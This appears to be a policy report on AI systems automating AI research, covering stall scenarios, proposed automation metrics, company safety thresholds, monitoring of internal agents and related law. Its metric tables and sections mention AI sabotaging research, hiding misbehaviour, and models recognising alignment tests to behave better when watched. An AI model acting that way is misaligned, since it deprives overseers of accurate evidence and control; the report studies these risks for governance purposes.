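Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software, gives some idea of life after a stall. According to Anthropic, the model found more than ten thousand serious or critical flaws in the project's first weeks. The slow part of cyber defence then shifted from finding flaws to fixing them.

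The people who maintain a program have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Users then have to install it.

A stall would let maintainers catch up on the flaws that models find, but only if they also controlled the flaws in new code. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has found 10,000 flaws and maintainers fix 500 a month. If models stop improving and nobody adds new flaws, the maintainers finish in 20 months. If new code adds 400 flaws a month, they need more than eight years. If instead a stronger model arrives every six months and finds 10,000 more, the backlog grows by 7,000 each time.

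Attackers would also benefit from the delay. A model that can find a flaw for the maintainer can often find it for an attacker, so each flaw stays dangerous until it is fixed. AI can write many of the fixes, so the bottleneck becomes testing them and persuading people to install them.

Other work would probably follow the same pattern. AI would do one step almost for free, and organisations would spend years reorganising the other steps around it. The speed would depend on what caused the stall. If ideas had run out, companies could move chips from training to serving customers, and AI would become cheap and plentiful. If chips or power were short, the shortage would limit both training and serving customers, so today's models would spread slowly too. After a financial crash, there might be plenty of cheap compute but fewer companies left to build products with it.

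### Governing a stall

Favaro and Clark think stalled progress would give governments the most time to adapt. But institutions can take years to make a single change. Under current guidance, banks should move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035. A two-year stall is short by comparison. It would be best spent on slow tasks that are worth doing however AI develops, such as repairing old software and training people to test AI systems.

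A stall would also weaken any control that depends on a few companies having the best models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Bank of England notes that users can disable or remove the safeguards of such models more easily. In a stall, open-weight developers would have time to catch up with the best private models, and anyone with enough hardware could eventually run a model just as capable. Rules that apply only when a company releases a more capable model would then rarely apply, and governments would have to rely more on protecting likely targets and punishing misuse. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has called for countries, including China, to cooperate on testing models both before and after release. Testing after release would matter more in a stall.

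The hardest question would be whether the stall was permanent. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for almost three years before it fell steeply, so a long plateau in one measure is weak evidence of a permanent stall. The cause of a stall is a better sign of whether it will end than how long it has lasted. A memory shortage has a rough end date, because manufacturers know when their new factories will open. Investors can return within months of a crash. Nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up, and past gaps between breakthroughs may not be a useful guide when AI systems are also searching for it.

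Progress could also resume abruptly. Suppose companies had no new data centres for two years, but their researchers still doubled algorithmic efficiency each year using small models. If new data centres then quadrupled their compute, the next large training run would have 16 times the effective compute of the last. A government could anticipate part of this jump by regularly asking companies how efficient their small models had become. If it had closed its testing teams during the apparent stall, it would have to rebuild them after the new model was finished.

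## Indicators that would tell the three scenarios apart

A government that wanted to know whether progress had stalled, or whether people still chose the direction of research, would need regular figures from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others measure how fast AI improves. The rest concern oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Chan and colleagues are most interested in the gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

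### The proposed metrics

| Metric | What it counts | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating a paper or picking an idea to test | Companies and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and the answers can leak into training data |
| Trials with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams compare on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | The result depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
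| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | An AI that sabotages on request might never do so unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models cheat, deceive or sabotage in test settings | Companies and outside testers | Models may notice the test and behave better |
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a fixed score needs each year | Companies, with rough outside estimates | The gain may have nothing to do with AI doing research |
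| Staff survey | How much researchers think AI helps with each kind of task | Companies | People misjudge the effect, and may forget tasks that AI has taken over |
| High-stakes decisions | What part AI played in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, designing experiments, reviewing AI's work and so on | Companies | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
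| Defects | Share of AI-made code and analyses with faults, by level of review | Companies | Some faults stay hidden |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies | The AI may hide successfully, and a misunderstanding can look like sabotage |
| Headcount | Number of researchers, and how widely their performance varies | Companies, with outside estimates from sites such as LinkedIn | Companies also hire and fire for other reasons |
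| Compute by use | Split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies, with rough outside estimates | More efficient agents need less compute for the same work |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies | Dearer chips raise it too |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Companies | Approval may be a formality |

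Companies hold most of this information, and outsiders would find it hard to verify. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company looking for investors has an incentive to overstate it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But a total can accelerate even when no company in it does. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The same could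 happen to a total for research compute.

The capital share has a similar weakness, because it can rise even when AI does no more of the work. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half, the same compute costs $12 billion and the share rises to 86%. Data on how the company uses its compute would help, since extra spending on internal agents is better evidence of automation than a larger training run.

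A company's research headcount can rise even as it approaches full automation. When AI does most of a job, the part that still needs a person becomes more valuable, so the company may keep hiring researchers until shortly before it can do without them.

Misalignment tests are becoming less informative as models improve. In November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models had become better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked like a trap. A falling rate of misbehaviour in such tests could therefore mean that models behave better or that they recognise more of the tests.

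Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and they might barely register the last step. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the research a hundred times as fast as people would, research as a whole runs about 17 times as fast. If AI then takes over four fifths of the remaining human work, its share rises only from 95% to 99%, but the overall pace triples to about 50 times the original.

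Toner and colleagues expect the same difficulty with benchmarks. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University arranges research tasks on a ladder, from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. There may be little data from the top rung until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. Kanke's tests and those of Zhong and colleagues have since begun to cover ideas, but neither requires a model to run a research programme.

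### Expected readings in each scenario

People who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can usually both fit a surprising result to their own view. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one side attributes to limited general intelligence and the other to poor software tools that will soon be fixed. Writing down in advance what each indicator should show under each scenario makes it harder to reinterpret results afterward.

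The next table compares the three scenarios on eight indicators. For most of them, Chan and colleagues or Toner and colleagues say which way the figure would move as automation grows. The stall column and the two rows with an asterisk are inferences from the scenarios' definitions.

| Indicator | Stall | Human-directed scenario | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability growth | Falls at all the leading companies | Holds or rises, then levels off if the human share stays fixed | Rises if each improvement speeds up the next |
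| Gains at fixed compute | Shrink if ideas run short, but may last a while if only chips do | Continue | Large and sustained |
| Share of research decisions made by AI | Any level | High for routine choices, low for which problems to pursue | Nearly all, including which problems to pursue |
| Staff time on direction and review | Depends on how far automation had gone | Takes up most of the working week | Little on direction, possibly a lot on review |
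| Spending on compute relative to staff | Flat, or lower if funding dries up | Rises | Rises further |
| How often people overrule AI proposals* | Any rate | Regularly on direction, less often on execution | Almost never |
| Effect of removing people from one project* | Large if AI lacks judgment, small if it does not | Work continues but drifts towards less useful problems | Little or no loss |
| Gap between internal and released models | Narrows as releases catch up | Steady, or somewhat wider | Widens, because the best model is most valuable inside the company |

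### Telling a stall from continued progress

The indicators in the first two rows are the most useful for distinguishing a stall from the other two scenarios. Outsiders can partly track both by testing released models, but they need results from several companies to tell a stall from one company's bad year.

When the gap between internal and released models grows, progress looks slower to outsiders than it is. Suppose a company's models improve at a constant pace, but over one year the delay before release grows from three months to nine. Outsiders see only six months of progress in that year, so the pace appears to halve. If the internal pace had doubled at the same time, they would see no change. Toner and colleagues count this gap among the easiest indicators to collect, since a company would only have to disclose when it began using each model.

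A company might also slow down on purpose. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. A flatter capability curve in the following months could reflect that choice rather than limits on chips or ideas.

Spending on compute relative to staff is a less useful indicator. It should rise in both scenarios where progress continues, and a chip shortage could also raise it during a stall.

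### Telling human direction from full automation

A fast pace of AI research does not show that people no longer direct it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had not accounted for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Full automation could also occur without a fast pace. The Institute for Progress finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but says that researchers understand much less about how much this will speed up AI.

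Four indicators bear directly on who directs the research: AI's share of decisions, the time staff spend on direction, how often people overrule AI, and what happens when people leave a project. Companies hold nearly all the data, and two of the indicators would require new experiments or records.

AI's share of decisions depends on how one weights them. Suppose agents choose 990 small experiments and people choose ten large ones that use 95% of the research compute. AI has made 99% of the choices but controls only 5% of the compute. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people. This is a good measure because it shows how far managers trust AI's judgment when a mistake would waste a lot of compute. They also suggest estimating the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to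 be the first author.

Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff after each major decision about whether AI supplied the options, analysed them, raised a concern that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. These answers are more informative than a single percentage because they can show AI's influence even when a person makes the final choice. For example, if AI draws up the three options a person picks from, it has already ruled out the others.

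The time people spend directing research distinguishes human-directed acceleration from full automation better than the time they spend reviewing it. Favaro and Clark expect people to put most of their effort into oversight under full automation, so long hours of review fit either scenario. New kinds of human work would be a separate indicator. If researchers keep finding that progress requires something AI can't yet do, the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe becomes more likely, and so does a lasting human role.

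If the rate at which people overrule AI falls from 20% to 2%, it could mean that the AI's proposals have improved or that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A company could check by mixing deliberately poor research proposals in with the real ones, much as Chan and colleagues propose to test defences against sabotage. If reviewers still rejected most of the planted proposals, the low rate for real ones would suggest that the AI's proposals had improved.

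The most direct test of whether human direction matters is to remove people from a project. A company could take pairs of similar projects, let AI agents run one of each pair alone for a few months, and have people direct the other as usual. Wen and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they stopped giving their agents starting directions, and the agents scored lower. Chan and colleagues caution that interpreting such a comparison depends on what the people do. If they mainly supervise, a better result for the mixed team shows that supervision still helps. If they work on separate tasks in parallel, a better result is little evidence about supervision. The trial would also have to last long enough to reveal a poor choice of problem, which could take longer than a company is willing to wait.

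The two groups of indicators are most useful together. Observers would need both to identify a "fizzle", in which capability growth slows at every company while AI makes nearly all the research decisions.

### Getting at the private indicators

Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. METR has published a proposal to better inform the public about such risks.

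*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, the research group where Chan works, recommends giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned its models are. This would cover several of Chan and colleagues' metrics, including permission lists, and would let evaluators compare the written rules with actual practice.

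GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports seem frequent enough for the human-directed scenario, but they might be too infrequent for full automation, since Forethought guesses that software could then double in efficiency every month or two. At that pace, the software would become about three to eight times as efficient between reports.

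### How dated forecasts have fared

Expert opinion has shifted too quickly to be much of an indicator. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. By the time its host, Rob Wiblin, published a video on why many experts had come to expect advanced AI later than before, opinion was already shifting back. A forecast with a date and a number is more useful because later evidence can count against it.

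Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was probably too low, since METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, or about 1.7 counting only the part it attributed to AI. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3, and AI's part of that would be about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. The average for the whole year might also be lower than the pace in October.

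***AI 2027***, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces systems far more capable than people. thezvi puts the near-doubling in speed at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The comparison is inexact because *AI 2027* gives speeds for algorithmic progress, while METR measured benchmark scores. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, METR's central estimate implies that AI has made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a range of 1.4 to 3.4 for algorithmic progress, so the lead of several months is uncertain. The scenario has so far done well at predicting the direction and rough size of the speed-up. Its most extreme speeds remain untested because they depend on a degree of automation that no company has reached.

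In May, Clark reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it not unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's standard tests cannot reliably measure this, because their estimates become unreliable beyond about 16 hours. Clark also listed OpenAI's goal of having an AI research intern by September, which the company says it met under its own definition.

Jack Clark gave a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, those figures imply a chance of about 43% for 2028. No single outcome can prove a 60% forecast wrong, but Clark also made a firmer prediction. He thinks that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that people will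 have to fix with a new invention. That goes too far, because a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also cause the delay.

The wording of Clark's forecast is also open to dispute, because a model might train its successor entirely by itself while following a plan that people had chosen. The forecast could then come true in the human-directed scenario. The closest public test he cites is PostTrainBench, in which AI agents try to improve small open models with further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that the developers' human researchers had trained. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent could decide what kind of model to build next.

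Clark did not expect full automation in 2027 because AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. It has since done so in mathematics, but not clearly in AI research.

According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. It is too early to check this forecast, but the dates in such an extrapolation depend on the curve chosen. In published figures, the share of measured work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 90% in late November 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches 90% around the end of January 2027. Even 100% would not mean full automation, since people still give the instructions.

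In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model that gives a much later date, with AI research 99% automated in about 2032. By the end of 2027, the share of Anthropic's research compute going to experiments that AI chose without human instruction would be strong evidence for or against Todd's forecast. Anthropic would have to start recording that share and let an outsider check it.

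## Company thresholds and legal duties for AI-accelerated research

Figures on AI's share of research matter more if someone has to act on them, and some AI companies have promised to do so in voluntary safety policies. These policies set thresholds, which are abilities or rates of progress that the company considers dangerous. For each threshold, the company explains how it will test for it and what it will do once it is reached. For example, a company might have biologists test whether each new model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and add stronger filters to any model that could.

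Anthropic includes faster AI research among its thresholds because it could bring all the other dangers sooner. A company that expects two years to prepare for a dangerous ability would have only one if its models started improving twice as fast.

### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out two tests, and meeting either one is enough. The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. The speed test is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons.

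By double the rate, Anthropic means that a single year brings the progress that would normally take two, measured against a baseline pace. Its example is a baseline year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81. The pace relative to this baseline is therefore:

pace = ln(yearly growth in effective compute) / ln(9)

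Growth of 81-fold gives a pace of 2. Growth of 18-fold sounds like a doubling, but gives only 1.3.

If compute still triples each year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold for combined growth to reach 81-fold, which means three years of algorithmic progress in one. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, that would take an uplift of about 7.4. This is why Anthropic distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. The February 2026 version of the policy was ambiguous about this distinction, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers noticed.

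The reference period has changed too. In 2025 Anthropic compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which it estimated as 35-fold growth in effective compute a year. Doubling that pace would have meant roughly 1,000-fold growth a year. The current policy has no fixed dates. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

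The second comparison can raise the threshold. Anthropic's older models gained about 13.6 points a year on its capabilities index, so doubling that rate would require 27.2 points a year. METR suspects that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If three consecutive earlier generations had gained 17 points a year, doubling that rate would require 34.

The policy sets a lower standard of proof for what caused the doubling. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of it, rather than extra staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A stricter standard would have made the threshold almost useless, since even METR, with access to internal data, could only estimate AI's contribution tentatively.

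### What crossing the threshold requires

Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems
- examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings
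- become better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert

None of these requires the company to slow down. The same policy recommends much more demanding measures for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should make a similar argument about its own insiders, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

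Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic says it changed the policy because, if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a real problem, but Anthropic relaxed its own obligations about nine months before announcing that it had crossed the threshold. Whether it follows the stricter standard now depends largely on whether its competitors accept it too.

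There is one exception. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence, because OpenAI reports rapid progress in automating its own research. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

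Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. According to KSL, the officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded to METR's findings. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, receive the risk reports. A report needs their approval only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

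### From the February report to the August report

In its first risk report under the new policy, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. METR objected to the design of the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR recommended that Anthropic publish other kinds of evidence, especially indicators that would give earlier warning.

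By August the answer was much less clear. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason it continued.

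METR also read a private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures there implied a factor of 1.97. This is less than two, so the public sentence was literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to two. On the capabilities index, with a baseline of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be 0.4 points a year. No existing measurement is nearly that precise. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3.

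METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra, commenting on her colleagues' more recent assessment of the company, thought the threshold had probably been crossed by then.

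The disagreement over July is therefore smaller than it seems. Both sides thought the models were fairly safe and the pace was close to double, but they differed over how much of this the public should have been able to learn from the report.

### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks in a prospectus for investors. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that Anthropic might "imminently meet" its threshold.

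On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

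Letting expectations count is reasonable because benchmarks measure a model only after the research that produced it is over. If Anthropic had to wait for results from several new models to confirm a doubling, its safeguards might not be in place until months after the acceleration they were meant for.

Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a benchmark trend, however. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of its forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's public assessment. A company could therefore declare a threshold met early, out of caution, or forecast slower progress to avoid declaring it. Anthropic declared early out of caution, although a company about to sell shares may also not mind telling investors that it expects its progress to speed up.

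Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company may have disclosed the news in a securities filing first because the law holds companies liable for misleading investors. McCandlish had promised in a 5 November statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, to publish a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

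Anthropic had started on some of the required work before it announced the crossing. It launched its moonshot security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months early. It built an automated system for this and compared the results with those of bug bounties it ran between April and September. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons, so it doesn't show that the system is equally good at finding weaknesses in other safeguards.

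Parts of the monitoring were also running by August. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. In a sample of more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. People can't directly watch research at that scale, so their oversight depends on how well the automated monitors select cases for human review.

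The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help the public check future decisions about the threshold. However, the company promised them access for a separate reason, as part of the plan for a slower pace described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The duty to have risk reports reviewed may contain a loophole. Anthropic must get a full outside review whenever a report has important redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. The November decision was about expected progress, and Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that no current model triggers the duty, even though the company as a whole has met the threshold. This argument would be hard to reconcile with its plan to publish reviewed reports once it crosses the threshold, and nothing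 suggests that Anthropic intends to make it. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative, but thezvi's commentary on the August report notes that it had not done so at that time.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds, which the table takes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical.

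| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that triggers it | Replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
| Pace that triggers it | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially faster than historical rates |
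| Main consequence | The five measures above | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review that can cover large internal deployments |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| Outside check | Required in some cases | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

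OpenAI's Critical level has the most severe consequence, but its fivefold pace, meaning five years of progress at the 2024 rate in one year, is far above anything METR measured at Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier and requires much less of the company. Google DeepMind's wording on pace is so loose that two careful people could disagree about whether the same data showed that the company had crossed its threshold.

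The 2024 baseline in OpenAI's framework has an advantage over Anthropic's because nobody can later revise how fast models improved in 2024. Its drawback is that OpenAI's reasoning models improved unusually quickly that year. All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. This is a weakness even when they are honest, because crossing a threshold places burdens on the company and most of the evidence is ambiguous.

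### What the law asks about internal use

A model can speed up research inside a company for months before its release, so rules that begin at release would not cover much of this use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering internal use. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

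Such a company must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. A company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and one that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

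Faster research does not by itself trigger these duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose research doubles in speed has to consider whether that makes such an incident more likely, but it has no duty to report the doubling. The law also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which could make a voluntary threshold legally binding. But Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

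The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. One of these risks is losing human control of a model, and the code lists AI that creates or improves other AI as a possible source of it. The code therefore addresses AI-driven AI research more directly than SB 53 does. However, the Act may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only internally, even if that model did most of the work of designing a later one sold in Europe.

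At the federal level, the United States has an agreement but no binding rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. Because the controls cover training, a company that followed the accord would have to monitor models that no customer had used.

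Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord singles out cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unauthorized access to computer systems. A company could satisfy an auditor on all of these dangers without disclosing how fast its research was going or how much of it AI directed. An executive order signed the same day directed the government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but a definition would not by itself create a duty to report.

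Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and by limiting how fast AI can improve itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes these measures as a minimum and says that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. If Congress passed such a law without equivalent requirements, California's duties on internal use could disappear.

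### Whether a speed threshold can detect full automation

In the only case so far, Anthropic crossed its threshold because the speed test detected faster progress, while people were still directing the research. In the company's August measurements, Claude led about a quarter of the work from high-level instructions and had full autonomy in none of it.

The test could also miss full automation. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Suppose the company hands all its research to AI just as its supply of chips stops growing. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency rises ninefold while compute stays flat. Effective compute still grows ninefold, so the test registers no acceleration even though people no longer choose what to research.

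Even if the speed requirement were raised to OpenAI's fivefold, meeting it would not show that research was fully automated. If people kept 5% of the work, research could go up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law, so people could in principle still choose every project at a fivefold pace. Very fast progress would make full automation more likely, because people would have less time for each decision.

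Anthropic's substitution test comes closer to identifying when people stop directing research, since a model that could replace every research scientist would need research judgment. But the test measures only what models can do, and a company under pressure might let a weaker model choose its experiments, or keep people in charge of a model that could manage without them. Meeting the substitution test after the speed test would also add no new duties, because both tests belong to the same threshold. Anthropic has considered adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, but its policy has no later threshold for when people give up direction of the research.

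The closest thing to such a trigger is Anthropic's rule that its risk reports must cover internal models whose research-related risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. Anthropic counts any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" among them. The rule depends on how the company uses a model, so it could apply even if progress had not sped up. But it only requires a report, and Anthropic decides what counts as large-scale and fully autonomous.

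## Proposals to slow AI development together, and how to verify it

A company that slows down when it crosses its own threshold may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. In their June 2026 essay, Favaro and Clark therefore made Anthropic's offer conditional. The company expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so and it could verify that they had. This is a prediction rather than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that do not yet exist.

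### What a pause by one company achieves

Any company could pause on its own immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation they consider missing.

Simple arithmetic supports slowing down together, because a company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by about the length of its lead. If the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, the rival catches up after three months and then pushes the frontier forward itself. The pause delays the frontier by three months, and a longer one would not delay it further. Slowing to half speed has the same limit, because the rival takes six months to catch up, and by then the leader has lost three months of progress. The real delay could be longer if the rival had been copying the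 leader's methods, or shorter if the chance to take the lead made the rival work faster.

A slowdown by American companies alone could delay the frontier only by about as long as their lead over Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers joined in or the gap widened.

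### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to keep training models but improve their capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent the time on alignment. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

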